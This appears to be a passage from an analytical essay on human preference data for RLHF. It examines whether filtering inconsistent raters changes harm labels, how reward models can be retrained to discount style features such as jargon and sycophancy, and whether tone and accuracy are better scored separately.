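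Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many ratings don't express a real preference. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They claim that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

The claim comes from data in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median of an inconsistency score. They then simulated panels of five and used a threshold of 50 to decide whether each panel's majority considered a prompt harmful.

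According to an appendix to the paper, panels of only consistent raters reversed 17 of 150 labels (11.3 per cent) compared with panels drawn from all raters, and panels of only inconsistent raters reversed 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, which is close enough to the published figure that it may be the source. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed about one label in nine rather than almost one in five.

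Even that rate would probably be lower in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average can change the label.

The filter clearly made the panels more severe, since consistent raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than inconsistent ones. There is no correct harm rating to compare their scores with, so the result can't show that the consistent raters were better judges.

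The inconsistency score may even count against good judges. It measures how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, relative to how much they vary overall. But two prompts about privacy may differ greatly in harmfulness. A rater who gives 10 to a question about how schools store records and 90 to a request for help stealing them looks less consistent than one who gives both 80.

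Repeating identical items is a sounder test, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that it can add as little as 5 per cent to the cost, as when 500 repeated ratings add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeated items would catch raters who click at random, but not those who prefer the warm answer every time. To catch those raters, a developer would have to show them the same content in two styles. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks with reworded items, and estimate that a programme including them takes 15 to 25 per cent more work.

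Screening can also discard legitimate disagreement. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, and they treat such differences as information about whom a system might harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so their filter may not exclude any particular group, but it would still give less say to people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering produces a better reward model.

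### Teaching reward models to ignore style

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward model trained on them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and the researchers trained the reward model to still score the original winner higher. The added examples train the model not to score an answer higher just because it contains jargon.

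After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5 per cent of test pairs, down from 39.4 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The original models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophantic answers less than people did, so the training overcorrected. The added examples always show the feature in the losing answer, which can teach a model to penalise the feature instead of giving it no weight. Training on pairs with the same content, labelled as ties, might avoid that.

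Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed. This suggests that the training did little to harm or improve the models' general ability to recognise good answers. Because the training aimed for agreement with people, a reward model corrected in this way would still copy any bias that most human raters share.

Reducing a preference model's bias towards style can also lower its test score. If the raters who labelled a test liked attractive formatting, a model that pays less attention to formatting will agree with them less often. *WorldPM* (2025) compares preference models' test results with and without an adjustment for style, and finds that the gap grows as the models get larger and train on more data. It attributes this to the larger models' weaker preference for style.

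### One score or two?

Removing tone discards something that users may rightly value. A frightened patient may understand and follow advice better when the same facts are delivered kindly. Evaluators can instead keep the tone and have raters score it separately from accuracy. If an answer gets 5 for warmth and 2 for accuracy, a developer can see what to fix, which wouldn't be clear from a single vote in the answer's favour.

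Those who favour a single judgement can reply that users receive the whole answer at once. Separate scores also have to be combined before anyone can rank models or train on the result, and somebody has to choose the weights. The votes provide no evidence, for example, that Arena's default weight for factuality is the right one.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) offers some evidence that combining scores from separate criteria can lower agreement between people and AI raters. When AI raters scored each criterion separately and people gave one overall judgement, the best agreement in three comparisons was 0.401, 0.682 and 0.644, where 1 is perfect. When the roles were reversed, the worst agreement was higher in each comparison, at 0.539, 0.688 and 0.645. The paper attributes this to the rule for combining the scores, called Pareto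 dominance, under which one answer normally beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. But two of the three differences are tiny, and agreement between people and AI raters doesn't show which method finds more errors.

The case for scoring accuracy and tone separately is stronger when the claims can be checked, because a kind tone can't make a wrong dose safe. Preferably, different people should give the two scores, to avoid a halo effect. A message of condolence may contain no facts to check, and a rater who ignored its warmth would miss most of what makes it good.
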